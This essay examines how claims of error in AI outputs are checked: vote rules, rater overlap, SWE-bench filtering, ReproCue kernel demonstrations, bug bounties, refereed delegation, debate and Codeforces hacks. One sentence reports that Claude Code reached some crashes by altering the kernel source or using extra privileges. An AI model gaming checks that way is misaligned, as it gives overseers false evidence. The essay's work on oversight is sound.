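# Who checks a rater's proof of error: automated tests, second raters and experts, and what the checking costs

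## Why a rater's claim of error needs checking

Companies that build AI systems pay people, called raters, to judge whether a model's response to a request is correct or acceptable. The response may be a program, a proof, a summary or a medical answer. Developers use the raters' labels to evaluate how often the model gets things right and to train it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training chatbots, the labels steer the model towards outputs that raters approve of. Bad labels make the evaluation inaccurate and the training harmful, because the model learns to write more of the faulty code that raters pass and to avoid the sound code they reject.

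Raters miss subtle errors even when they have experience and time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's contractors to review code in which other contractors had inserted bugs. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and they could run the code and look things up. They spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example but still caught fewer of the bugs than AI models did. The researchers attributed this mostly to short reviews, then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge of particular software libraries, then to the difficulty of some bugs.

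Labelling schemes often show each output to several raters and combine their verdicts, usually by majority vote. Under the single-objection rule, by contrast, a rater who believes an output contains an error flags it and submits a demonstration, such as a failing test, a counterexample, the exact step where a proof goes wrong, or a source that contradicts the output. An adjudicator, who may be a person or a program, decides whether the demonstration holds. One confirmed demonstration marks the output as wrong, however many raters passed it.

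Suppose a model writes a function that should return the median of a list of numbers. Two raters try it on 3, 1, 2, get 2, and pass it. A third tries 1, 2, 3, 4 and gets 3, where the right answer is 2.5. The function is broken even though most raters approved it, and anyone can confirm this by running the third rater's input. The two approvals count for little against that input because they show only that two raters found no error. But a rule that lets one rater's proof of error override the majority depends heavily on the adjudicator who checks the proof, because a rater who claims an error can also be wrong about the median.

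### What a vote does to errors that few people notice

Suppose three raters independently check 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are wrong. Each rater catches 30% of the wrong outputs and mistakenly flags 5% of the sound ones. If a is the chance that one rater flags a given output, the chance that all of k raters pass it is (1 − a)^k, so the chance that at least one flags it is 1 − (1 − a)^k. The chance that at least two of three flag it is 3a²(1 − a) + a³. For wrong outputs, a is 0.3, so the chance of at least one flag is 0.657 and the chance of at least two is 0.216. For sound outputs, a is 0.05, and the chances are about 0.143 and 0.007.

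| Rule | Wrong outputs caught, of 1,000 | Sound outputs marked wrong, of 9,000 | Share of marked outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater alone | 300 | 450 | 40% |
| Majority of three | 216 | about 65 | 77% |
| Any flag from three | 657 | about 1,284 | 34% |
| Any flag, if a faultless adjudicator confirms it | 657 | 0 | 100% |

When each rater misses an error more often than not, majority vote catches fewer errors than one rater working alone, and adding raters makes it worse. If each rater catches 30% of errors, a majority of five would catch only 163 of 1,000. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026) work out when majority vote matches the best possible way of combining labels. Their theorems assume raters who are right more than half the time on each class of item, so they don't cover raters who catch 30% of errors.

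Someone who minds missed errors and false alarms equally should prefer majority vote to the any-flag rule. In the example, majority vote makes 849 mistakes (784 missed errors and 65 sound outputs marked wrong), while the any-flag rule makes 1,627. But any rule that uses only the number of flags must accept or reject all outputs with exactly one flag together. There are about 1,659 of these, of which 441 are wrong and 1,218 are sound, so a lone flag is right about 27% of the time. These outputs include two thirds of all the errors that any rater noticed. Separating the wrong ones from the sound ones takes information beyond the count, which a demonstration can supply.

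Finding the errors counted in the table's last row requires examining 1,941 outputs. The flag rate (the share of outputs that receive at least one flag) is about 19%. The confirmation rate (the share of checked flags that adjudicators uphold) is 34% if the adjudicator examines each flagged output once and never errs. The confirmation rate depends strongly on how often the model is wrong, so an unchecked flag becomes less trustworthy as the model improves, even if the raters don't change. With the same raters and only 1% of outputs wrong, the three would flag about 66 wrong outputs and 1,412 sound ones, so fewer than one in twenty flagged outputs would actually be wrong.

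The rates of 30% and 5% are assumptions, but they are fairly close to what experimenters have measured in related work. *Keep calm and carry on* recounts an experiment in which more than 600 peer reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* received papers with nine major errors inserted. On average they found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine, or roughly 30%. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct assessments. Three independent raters with those rates would catch 410 of the 1,000 errors under a majority rule and 824 under an any-flag rule, but the any-flag rule would also produce about 2,439 false flags (flags on outputs with no relevant error). The pattern therefore holds for raters who catch somewhat more errors, though the number of false flags rises.

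### Raters who miss the same things

The formula 1 − (1 − a)^k assumes that raters miss errors independently. Real raters together catch fewer errors than it predicts, because some errors are harder to see than others. If each rater catches half of the 1,000 errors 60% of the time and never catches the other half, the average is still 30%, but three raters together catch 468 errors instead of 657. This overlap raises the majority-vote count to 324, but that count can't exceed the any-flag count, since any output with two flags also has one. False flags cluster in the same way, so the count of 1,284 is probably too high as well.

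Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through eleven configurations of AI reviewers. The best configuration caught 71 errors, and all eleven together caught 93. If the configurations had missed errors independently of one another, almost none would have escaped all eleven, given their individual catch rates. In all seven cases that did escape, Litvak had deleted information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. Together, the configurations produced 3,641 comments on the ten papers. Litvak did not measure how many of these were false, and notes that doing so would require experts to check each flagged issue by hand.

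Other researchers have measured the overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. Kohli computed the effective number of judges as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With φ at 0.39, nine judges carry as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a bank of ten AI judges is worth 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agree. People's errors seem to overlap less. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, though the estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable. These effective numbers describe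 the averaging of votes, so they cannot replace k in the any-flag formula. But they suggest that the 657 in the table is a ceiling for raters with those average catch rates, and that hiring more raters of the same sort will raise that figure more slowly than the formula predicts.

### One flag without an adjudicator

A well-known benchmark was built using a rule close to the one in the third row of the table. SWE-bench tests AI systems on real bug reports from twelve open-source Python projects. The system proposes a code change, and hidden tests check whether it works. Some of those tests were unfair. In one task, the bug report described an option that a function ignored. The hidden test required a specific deprecation warning, word for word, that the report never mentioned, so a correct repair would almost certainly have failed.

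OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers with Python experience screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers examining each task. Each developer scored the clarity of the bug report and the fairness of the tests from 0 to 3, where 2 or more meant that the task should be removed. OpenAI used the highest of the three scores, reasoning that annotators easily miss problems, so one objector out of three was enough to remove a task. It also removed tasks in which an annotator had reported other major problems. The filter removed 68.3% of the tasks. If the annotators had judged independently, each would have needed to object to only about 32% of the tasks to produce that figure.

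OpenAI conceded that taking the most severe score removes more sound tasks, and called the filter "likely to be overzealous". The announcement doesn't describe anyone checking an objection before the task was dropped, so readers can't tell from it how many of the roughly 1,160 discarded tasks were sound. This waste was tolerable for a benchmark, since OpenAI wanted 500 good tasks and had slightly more than that left. Labelling for training has less room for waste. Marking a sound output as wrong puts a false label in the training data, and discarding every disputed output loses the most informative cases. Even with the low bar for objections, some faulty tests remained, as OpenAI's own audit found in 2026. The parallel with AI feedback is only partial, because the developers were judging test questions and not a model's answers.

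### Lowering the threshold without asking for evidence

Rejecting an item on more than one "invalid" vote but less than a majority might work well enough to make demonstrations of error unnecessary. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) looked for such a threshold in *Beyond Consensus*, using fourteen AI models as judges. The judges assessed feedback that AI models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and human experts labelled the feedback from six of those models for comparison. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues then rejected any item that at least four of the fourteen judges voted "invalid". This "minority veto" caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, against 19.2% for majority vote.

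The researchers mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, and the veto did this well. Its largest error across the six models was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for majority vote after the researchers had repaired missing judgments. Without the repair, majority vote was off by as much as 14.8 points, while the veto's results hardly changed. But the researchers chose four votes using the human labels, and labelling the feedback of five of the six models took an estimated 200 hours.

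The veto looks much weaker as a method for labelling individual outputs. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, and the veto wrongly rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. In a batch of 100 items, it would catch about two of the seven or eight invalid ones and reject about four valid ones. The roughly five misses and four false rejections nearly cancel in the total, so the estimate of the total can be good even when the individual labels are poor.

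In the same study, all fourteen judges missed 26% of the invalid feedback items. Fourteen independent judges who each caught a fifth would all have missed only about 4%. At least one judge objected to the other 74%, but the veto caught 31%, so roughly 43% of the invalid items drew an objection but too few to trigger the veto. Lowering the threshold to one vote would catch those items, but it would also reject any valid feedback that a single judge objected to. These judges were AI models with a marked tendency to approve, and human raters may split differently, but the objections are again a mix of correct and mistaken ones, as in the arithmetic above.

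### Candidates for the adjudicator

No one appears to have published a trial of the whole scheme on AI outputs, in which paid raters must demonstrate an error, an adjudicator checks the demonstration, and one confirmed error decides the label. The closest is a smaller experiment by McAleese and colleagues, who had an AI critic look for problems in ChatGPT training examples that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic named a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that it pointed to a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

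A specific claim of error therefore seems to help people notice problems they would otherwise miss. But the critic also selected which answers the contractors saw, and those answers may have been worse to begin with, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the claim. The claims also came from a model and were written in prose, with no test to run. The remaining 76% of cases matter as much here, because the critic had named a problem and the contractor did not find it serious enough to change the verdict much.

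Other flaggers are wrong far less often. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), two coders checked 1,987 substantive review comments on changes to the instruction files that guide AI coding agents, and confirmed only 25 (1.26%) as false. The true share may be higher, because their strongest kind of evidence for a comment was that the author later changed the passage, and an author may give way even when the reviewer is wrong. Even so, flags this accurate would hardly need an adjudicator. But the only way to find out whether a given pool of paid raters resembles those reviewers or the AI critic is to check some of their flags.

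A rater's demonstration of an error can be false, or it can be true but irrelevant. *Defake-o3* (2026) gives examples of both, though its evidence came from software that explains why an image is AI-generated, not from raters. Three annotators judged each piece of evidence, which consisted of a marked region of the image and a sentence about the supposed flaw in it. Some of the evidence described normal hands as defective. Other evidence pointed to smooth skin, which was really there but which a retouched photograph might also show.

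The cheapest way to check a rater's claim of error is with a program. A harness is software that runs a submitted test or counterexample in a controlled environment and reports the result. For the median function, it would show instantly whether the output and the test disagree. Whether the output is wrong depends on the specification, the statement of what the output was required to do. As SWE-bench's deprecation warning shows, a test can require something that the specification doesn't. Using a harness therefore leaves open who checks the test against the specification.

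A second rater, or an AI model in that role, can also assess evidence of error that automated tests cannot check, such as a contradicting source or a false step in an argument. It is uncertain whether someone who would probably have missed the error unaided can recognise it once a colleague points it out, and still reject a well-worded but mistaken objection. McAleese and colleagues warn that bugs imagined by an AI critic can mislead people into mistakes they might otherwise have avoided.

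That leaves experts, who can judge both the demonstration and the specification behind it. But they are scarce, and the experts in *EduPanel* missed more than half of the planted errors. Anyone who sends disputes to experts has to decide how many to send and how far to trust the answers.

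## What a rater should have to submit

Checking a flag can take a second or a whole day, depending largely on what the rater submits. If a rater writes "this function mishandles lists of even length", the adjudicator has to read the function, guess what the rater means and look for an input that shows the error. If the rater writes "1, 2, 3, 4 returns 3 and should return 2.5", the adjudicator only has to run one line. Someone has to find that input either way, and a scheme that requires demonstrations gives this work to the rater, who has already studied the output. A rater who can't find a failing input may also realise that the function was right before anyone else spends time on the flag.

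### Forms of demonstration

For code, a rater usually demonstrates an error with a failing test, which consists of an input, the result the program gives and the result it should give. After a harness has run the test, the adjudicator still has to compare the expected result with the specification. The rater can shorten that work by quoting the sentence that requires the result, though nobody could have quoted such a sentence for SWE-bench's deprecation warning. The time a rater needs to find a failing test varies widely. A failing input for the median function takes a minute to find, while a bug in an operating system may appear only on a certain processor, with certain options enabled, after a certain sequence of operations.

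A counterexample to a mathematical claim can take much less work to check than to find. Suppose a model claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. The claim holds from 0 to 39, so a rater who tries the values in order finds a counterexample on the forty-first attempt. The adjudicator only has to check that at n = 40 the expression equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41. But counterexamples work only against claims about every case. If a model wrongly claims that a number with some property exists, the rater has to prove that no such number exists, and the adjudicator has to read the proof.

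When the output is a proof, the rater can name the line that goes wrong and explain why it doesn't follow. The well-known "proof" that 1 = 2 sets a equal to b and later divides both sides by a − b, which is zero. An adjudicator can confirm the error from those two lines alone. Other flaws take longer to confirm. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, disclose that an earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because they had misdefined one of its conditions. A definition can't be false by itself, so an adjudicator checking such a flaw has to work through the proof to find what fails because of it. A proof with a false step can still have a true conclusion, so the specification has to make clear whether the task was to prove something or only to get the right answer.

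For a factual claim, the rater submits a source, the exact passage and its location. A program can confirm that the passage appears in the source, but a human adjudicator has to judge whether it contradicts the output. If the output gives the number of patients in a trial as 240 and the rater quotes a sentence giving 310, both may be right, because 310 patients may have enrolled and 240 finished. The adjudicator also has to decide which source to believe when two conflict. Most of the rater's effort goes into finding the source, which can take a long time if the false claim is obscure.

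Some flags concern how a model behaves across many responses. Suppose a chatbot invents a refund policy in one in twenty conversations. If the label covers only one response, the transcript of it is enough. For a claim about the chatbot in general, the rater should submit the exact prompt, the settings, the number of attempts and all the results, including the good ones, because anyone who tries often enough can collect several bad transcripts. An adjudicator who repeats the prompt twenty times has a 36% chance of seeing no fault (0.95²⁰), and needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Checking the claim can take nearly as much work as demonstrating it.

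### Runnable evidence in the Linux kernel

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. Developers email proposed changes, called patches, to the maintainers of each part of the kernel. Google's Sashiko, an AI review system, examines patches and sends warnings about suspected bugs. A maintainer then has to work out whether each bug can occur.

*Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents ReproCue, a pair of AI agents that take such a warning and try to write a program that makes the kernel fail in the way described. The researchers first had AI agents reproduce 806 old bugs. The agents succeeded with 317, and the researchers recorded the steps and settings that had worked in each part of the kernel. Given a new warning, one agent writes the program while the other builds a suitable kernel and starts it in a virtual machine.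 When an attempt fails, the kind of failure determines which agent acts next.

On 100 recent Sashiko warnings, ReproCue crashed the kernel 52 times and produced the failure described in the warning 49 times. In the other three cases, it triggered a similar fault elsewhere in the code. The researchers posted the 49 working demonstrations to the patches' email threads. Maintainers answered 35 and confirmed 34, or 69.4% of those sent. They rejected one because it reached the crash by brute force and so had little practical use. For comparison, the researchers sampled a month of emails from Sashiko, which sends only text, and from Syzbot, an automated system that runs the kernel on generated inputs and reports the crashes. The last column below shows the confirmed reports divided by the answered ones.

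| Reports | Answered | Confirmed, of all sent | Confirmed, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sashiko, text only | 21.2% | 9.3% | 44% |
| Syzbot, with a crash | 19.5% | 16.4% | 84% |
| ReproCue, with a matching demonstration | 71.4% | 69.4% | 97% |

The gap between 9.3% and 69.4% arises because maintainers answered ReproCue's reports 3.4 times as often as Sashiko's and, when they answered, were 2.2 times as likely to confirm the bug. Syzbot's reports also start from a real crash, and maintainers upheld most of those they answered, but they answered them no more often than Sashiko's. The extra replies to ReproCue may therefore be partly due to the researchers following up on warnings that maintainers had already received. A paid adjudicator has to answer every flag, so the last column is the better guide for a labelling scheme.

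The comparison is observational, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because they sent only reports whose demonstration had worked. ReproCue had in effect already filtered out many of the false warnings, which would by itself raise the confirmation rate. A fairer comparison counts all 100 warnings that went into ReproCue. Maintainers confirmed 34 of them, still more than three times the rate for text alone. This corrects for the selection but not for the other differences between the two sets of emails.

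In the experiment, the ReproCue software wrote demonstrations using the cheaper of two AI models. Each warning took an average of 73 minutes and cost an average of 21 cents, or about 43 cents per successful demonstration. About 58% of the time went on warnings that ended without a demonstration. A rater paid only for confirmed demonstrations would have to cover the time and money spent on failed attempts, and would soon learn not to report difficult errors.

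The environment mattered as much as the program. Of the 100 warnings, 61 needed something other than the standard setup, such as a different processor or more memory. When the researchers stopped ReproCue from changing the environment, its successes fell from 49 to 11. A rater should therefore have to submit the versions and settings along with the test. The demonstration must also run against the output exactly as the model wrote it. In the same experiment, the general-purpose agent Claude Code produced 24 crashes, but it got eight of them by altering the kernel's source code or by using privileges that an ordinary program doesn't have.

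### Why reviewers reject reports

A demonstration can run perfectly without showing that anything is wrong. Bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to find security flaws, have long dealt with this problem. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 9,942 public reports from HackerOne, a platform that hosts such programmes, and classed 1,400 of them (14%) as invalid. That percentage is a poor guide to what reviewers receive, because companies and reporters choose which reports to publish and have little reason to publish the worst.

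The researchers listed the reasons for rejection in one category, the accidental disclosure of information, but did not count how often each occurred. Many of the reasons concern evidence that is accurate but irrelevant, such as an exposed file that was public anyway or software that behaved as its designers intended. Each reason suggests something that a submission form could ask for.

| Reason for rejection | What the form could ask for |
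|---|---|
| Reviewers can't reproduce the problem | Exact input, version and settings, and the result of a second run from a clean start |
| The behaviour is intended, or the data is public | The sentence of the specification that the output breaks |
| The fault lies outside the programme's scope or in someone else's software | The part of the output that is at fault |
| The finding is true but too minor to act on | The consequence for someone who relies on the output |
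| Someone has already reported it | The location of the error, so that software can group matching flags |

An experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that explicit reasons help whoever checks the reports, though it did not test a form like this. They asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to sort reports about disclosed information into valid and invalid. Given only the report, it caught 29% of the invalid ones. When they added similar past reports, with the reason for any rejection, it caught 86% and also recognised slightly more of the valid ones. When they instead added only the company's list of eligible products, it caught 33% and wrongly rejected more valid reports, perhaps because the lists were too general to settle a particular case. Attaching an entire specification to a flag may help an adjudicator just as little, which is a reason to make the rater quote the relevant sentence.

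The question about consequences needs particular attention because people who find a fault tend to overrate it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, most bugs that reach the kernel's security team are ordinary bugs that the reporter has wrongly classed as security flaws. The kernel's guidance now asks reporters who use AI to describe verifiable effects instead of speculating, and to provide a thoroughly tested program that triggers the bug, as summarised in Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*.

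It is better to hide the rater's name from the adjudicator, since reputation may affect the decision and hiding the name takes almost no effort. Zheng and colleagues compared 259 pairs of HackerOne reports that had similar content but different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 60% of pairs, and the one with the lower reputation did in 25%. In one case, two reporters submitted nearly the same demonstration to different companies. One company accepted the report from a reporter with a reputation score of 8,342, while the other company rejected the report from a reporter with a score of 44, calling it low impact. These results don't prove favouritism, because the companies may have had good reasons to differ and experienced reporters may write better reports.

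### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Some errors are in derivations too long for an adjudicator to read. A method from cloud computing lets the adjudicator settle such a dispute by checking a single step. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, considered a customer who pays several servers to run the same calculation. If the servers return different answers, the customer needs to know which is right, but the customer's own computer is too weak to redo the calculation.

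Two parties that start from the same point and reach different results must have diverged somewhere. Suppose a derivation has 1,024 steps. The adjudicator asks both parties for their result after step 512. If the results match, the parties diverge in the second half, and otherwise they diverge in the first. Either way, 512 steps remain. Each further round halves that number, so one step remains after ten rounds (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The parties agree on what went into that step and disagree on what came out, so the adjudicator carries it out and sees who is wrong. A derivation of a million steps would take twenty rounds.

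The later journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), guarantees that the customer gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to the training of neural networks and shows that it has other requirements. The parties must accept the same starting point and commit to their intermediate results before the questioning starts, usually by sending a hash, a short code computed from the data that makes later changes detectable. Otherwise a dishonest party could change its results to suit each question. If every party is dishonest, the adjudicator still accepts a wrong answer.

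Each step must also have exactly one right result, which isn't always true even of computer calculations. Rounding makes the sum of three numbers depend on the order of addition, and different chips add in different orders, so two servers can get different results even when both run the computation as specified. Arun and colleagues wrote software that makes every chip add in the same order, which added about 60% to the cost of running a small language model.

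In a labelling scheme, the output is already in writing, so the model can't change it later. The rater must commit to an alternative, or at least mark each midpoint as right or wrong. To do either reliably, the rater has to know the correct intermediate results, so the method saves time for the adjudicator but not for the rater. If the rater loses, that shows only that one step is sound, and the output may still be wrong elsewhere. When people do the checking, each round means waiting for a reply, so ten rounds may be too many. Asking for 31 intermediate results at a time would divide the 1,024 steps into 32 stretches of 32 and narrow the dispute to a single step in two rounds.

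Arguments in ordinary language rarely have steps with a single right result, but the parties can narrow the dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a reviewer who claims that a function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The programmer defends the function by tracing the calculation. The reviewer then disputes one call to a software library, the programmer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system uses a different version. A judge who understands little of the program can settle the dispute by looking up the version number.

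This narrowing fails when the objector knows that an argument is wrong but can't tell where. For example, mathematicians can prove that some very large numbers aren't prime without knowing any of their factors. Suppose a model argues that such a number is prime because it has no factor below X and none from X upwards. One of the two statements must be false, but perhaps nobody can tell which. The rater can still refute the conclusion by submitting the proof that the number isn't prime. In less exact subjects, the rater may have no such proof to submit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that arguments of this kind arose naturally in earlier debate experiments.

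Their remedy is to let the objector estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, instead of naming the false part. The author must then point to an estimate that is too high or too low, and loses if neither side can find a flaw. They prove that an honest objector can win on average against a false argument, using computation comparable to the author's. Under these rules, some correct arguments also lose, namely those whose conclusion depends delicately on many uncertain parts. The theorem concerns AI debaters, and it is unclear whether human raters could make sensible estimates.

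### Errors that are hard to demonstrate

The main objection to requiring demonstrations is that some real errors are hard to demonstrate. An answer may leave out a warning the reader needed, a program may fail once in a thousand runs, or a summary may mislead by emphasis even though every sentence is true. If adjudicators dismiss flags on such errors, the labels will systematically undercount them. A model trained on those labels would learn to avoid false statements, which raters can disprove, but would learn much less about avoiding omissions.

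ReproCue's results suggest that the loss could be large. Wu and colleagues also tried it on 100 old kernel bugs that were certainly real and that someone had triggered before, and it produced demonstrations for 64. If it did equally well on the real bugs among the 100 new warnings, about 77 of those warnings were right, including 28 of the 51 without a demonstration. The researchers also cite an evaluation that found 16 of 48 AI review threads incorrect. At that error rate, about 67 of the warnings were right, including about 18 of the 51. Both estimates are rough, but an adjudicator who dismissed all 51 would probably have rejected many real bugs. ReproCue also looks mainly for crashes, so it would miss a program that returns the wrong answer without crashing.

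Raters can demonstrate some of these errors. For an omission, they can quote the requirement and claim that nothing in the output meets it. Confirming the claim means searching the whole output, but a single passage that meets the requirement refutes it. This method wouldn't have helped with every deletion that Litvak's AI reviewers missed, because a rater has to know what should have been there.

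An intermittent fault is easier to show if the rater can force the conditions that cause it. One Sashiko warning concerned code that stops two monitoring tasks and then releases the memory of both. If an error interrupts the first stop, the second task keeps running and uses memory that has been released. To produce that error, ReproCue switched on a kernel testing feature that deliberately makes memory requests fail, then adjusted the program until the bug appeared.

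Matters of judgement are harder to settle this way. A rater can quote the passage that seems misleading and write a better one, but the adjudicator still has to decide whether the difference matters, and another adjudicator may disagree. The single-objection rule gives one person's opinion too much power in such cases. It makes more sense to keep the rule for requirements that an output either meets or doesn't, and to ask several raters about tone or emphasis.

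A scheme can provide a separate route for errors that a rater suspects but can't demonstrate. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* tells people who couldn't produce a program that triggers the bug to say so, because maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports. A rater could do the same by ticking a box for "no demonstration", marking the suspicious passage and describing what they tried. The flag alone would label the output "unresolved" rather than wrong until someone with more time or knowledge looked at it. This would keep a possibly faulty output from entering the training data as a good example.

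The separate route needs limits, since a vague suspicion takes far less work than a failing test. If both earn the same, raters will send suspicions and the adjudicators will be back to reading whole outputs, but if suspicions earn nothing, raters will not report the errors that the route is meant to catch. Paying a small amount for each undemonstrated flag that an adjudicator later confirms, but less than for a demonstrated one, would give raters a reason to report these errors and to write a test when they can.

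## Checking a demonstration by running it

Running a rater's test shows only whether the output and the test disagree, so a careful check includes steps before and after the run:

1. Check that the input is legal. If the specification promises that a list will never be empty, a crash on an empty list is no error.
2. Run the disputed output on the input in a clean environment, using the versions and settings that the rater recorded.
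3. Run a reference solution (an answer already accepted as correct) on the same input. If it fails the test too, the test is probably wrong.
4. Repeat both runs to exclude failures that happen by chance.
5. Check that the expected result follows from the specification.
6. Store the input, the settings, every result and the decision, so that someone can judge the flag again if the test or the reference turns out to be faulty.

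The disputed output and the reference each need a fresh copy of the environment. As *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) points out, a reference solution that runs on a live database can return the right value and still leave the data altered. The next program to use that database may then fail even if it is correct.

Suppose a rater flags a median function and submits the test median([1, 2, 3, 4]) = 2.5. A list of four numbers is a legal input, and the harness runs the function three times and gets 2 each time. The runs confirm that the function returns 2, but whether that is an error depends on the specification, which the runs don't check. If the specification says "return the median", the flag is right, because the usual convention for an even number of values is to average the middle two. If it asks for the lower median, the smaller of the middle two, then 2 is correct and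 the flag is false. Python's standard library has a function for each.

A reference solution written for the lower median would expose the rater's mistake, because it would also return 2 and fail the test. But if whoever wrote the reference had misread the specification as the rater did, the reference would return 2.5 and seem to confirm the flag.

### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines the correct result of a test. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the oracle problem as the difficulty of telling correct from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. They note that a person has to decide when there is no automatic oracle.

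*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) illustrates the problem with a function that identifies leap years. A year divisible by 4 is a leap year unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. A function that returns "false" for 1900 is therefore right, but the oracle needs a source for that answer. A rater who knew only the rule about dividing by 4 would submit a test that requires "true", and the harness would mark a correct function as failing.

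Some raters will ask an AI model to write the test. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which AI-written tests tended to check for what a program does instead of what it should do. Given a median function that wrongly returns 2, a model may write a test that requires 2. The function passes, and a rater who trusts the test will miss the error.

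A specification may also allow several right answers. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) gives the example of sorting records when two have the same key. If the task is to sort customers by surname, two customers called Singh can appear in either order. A test that requires one order may reject a correct program. The harness should instead check that the surnames are in order and that no customer is missing.

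When a trusted reference exists, the harness can run it to get the expected result. But *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) notes that real projects often have no such reference. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests using a reference where there is one and asking a person about requirements that remain unclear. For the median function, that person would only need to say whether "median" means the average of the middle two values or the lower one.

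### Hacks on Codeforces

Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, has used software to check claims of error for more than a decade. During a contest, it runs each solution on only a few tests, so some faulty solutions pass. A contestant who has solved a problem can "lock" it, giving up the right to submit a better solution, and then read the solutions of others in the same group of about forty people. If the contestant spots a bug in one, they can "hack" it by submitting an input that should make it fail.

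MikeMirzayanov, who created the site, describes the procedure in its contest rules. A program called a validator first checks the input against the limits in the problem statement. If the input is legal, the system runs the targeted solution on it. As qwexd explains in a guide for other users, the system then compares the solution's answer with the answer from a solution the organisers prepared in advance. A solution also fails if it crashes or runs for too long.

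*Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) collects the verdicts on 1,002,339 hacking attempts. The table combines its figures with the points the rules award.

| Verdict | What the software found | Points for the attacker | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | Legal input, and the solution failed | +100 | 42.1% |
| Unsuccessful | Legal input, and the solution passed | −50 | 39.2% |
| Invalid input | Input outside the stated limits | 0 | 15.4% |
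| Other | For example, a program meant to produce the input crashed | Usually 0 | 3.2% |

The paper also reports 393,382 successful hacks, which is 39.2% of the total, not 42.1%. On either figure, about half of the attempts with a legal input succeeded. Where a successful hack earns 100 points and a failed one loses 50, an attempt gains points on average if its chance of success is above one in three. Some contests award no points for hacks, so the shares don't measure how people respond to this reward.

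After a successful hack, the victim loses all points for the problem, no matter how many other contestants read the solution and found nothing wrong. Codeforces therefore closely parallels the single-objection rule. The victim can submit a new solution unless they have locked the problem, and the new solution must also pass the test that the old one failed.

An attacker on Codeforces submits only the input, and the jury's solution supplies the correct answer. An attacker who misunderstands the problem can therefore waste an attempt but can't get a sound solution rejected by claiming the wrong result. A labelling scheme with a trusted reference could work the same way. Asking raters for the result they expect would still be useful, because if it differs from the reference, either the rater is confused or the reference is faulty.

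Codeforces also requires attackers in its ordinary rounds to have passed the preliminary tests on the same problem. A labelling scheme could similarly require raters to solve a task before judging a model's answer to it. This would make raters slower and more expensive, but they would probably misread fewer specifications.

### When the checking software is wrong

The validator can be too strict or too loose. In a thread started by I_am_Polish_Girl, a user explained that one contest had accepted inputs containing x = 0, which the problem statement ruled out. The organisers removed those inputs, judged every solution again and cancelled the hacks that had used them. They could do this only because the system had kept the inputs. After another incident, MikeMirzayanov added an automatic warning when the validator's limits differ from those in the problem statement. It works only for simple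 limits, such as a number that must be between 1 and 10,000.

When a problem has several right answers, Codeforces uses a program called a checker to decide whether a contestant's answer is acceptable. The checker receives the input, the contestant's answer and the jury's answer. Fefer_Ivan writes in a Codeforces post that mistakes in the checker often have serious consequences, but that problem authors often neglect to test it. The site therefore lets them store test cases for the checking software, including right and wrong answers for the checker and legal and illegal inputs for the validator, the program that checks inputs.

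Mistakes in the jury's solution are harder to handle. When Leasier received an "unexpected verdict" on a hack, another user guessed that the input had also broken the jury's solution. In the comments on Codeforces' announcement of hacking after contests, a user explained that the system treats the jury's solutions as correct and reports a system failure when they aren't, which the problem's authors then have to investigate. Another user pointed out that authors and testers write several solutions to each problem, so if two of them disagree on an input, at least one is wrong. A labelling scheme could also send a flag to a person whenever two references give different answers.

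*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human attacker with an AI agent. A counterexample counts only if the validator accepts the input, the reference solution passes and the targeted program fails. Before attacking any program, the agent tests the validator with illegal inputs that the validator should reject and unusual legal ones that it should accept. The agent then tests the checker with wrong answers and unusual correct ones, and repairs any faults it finds in either.

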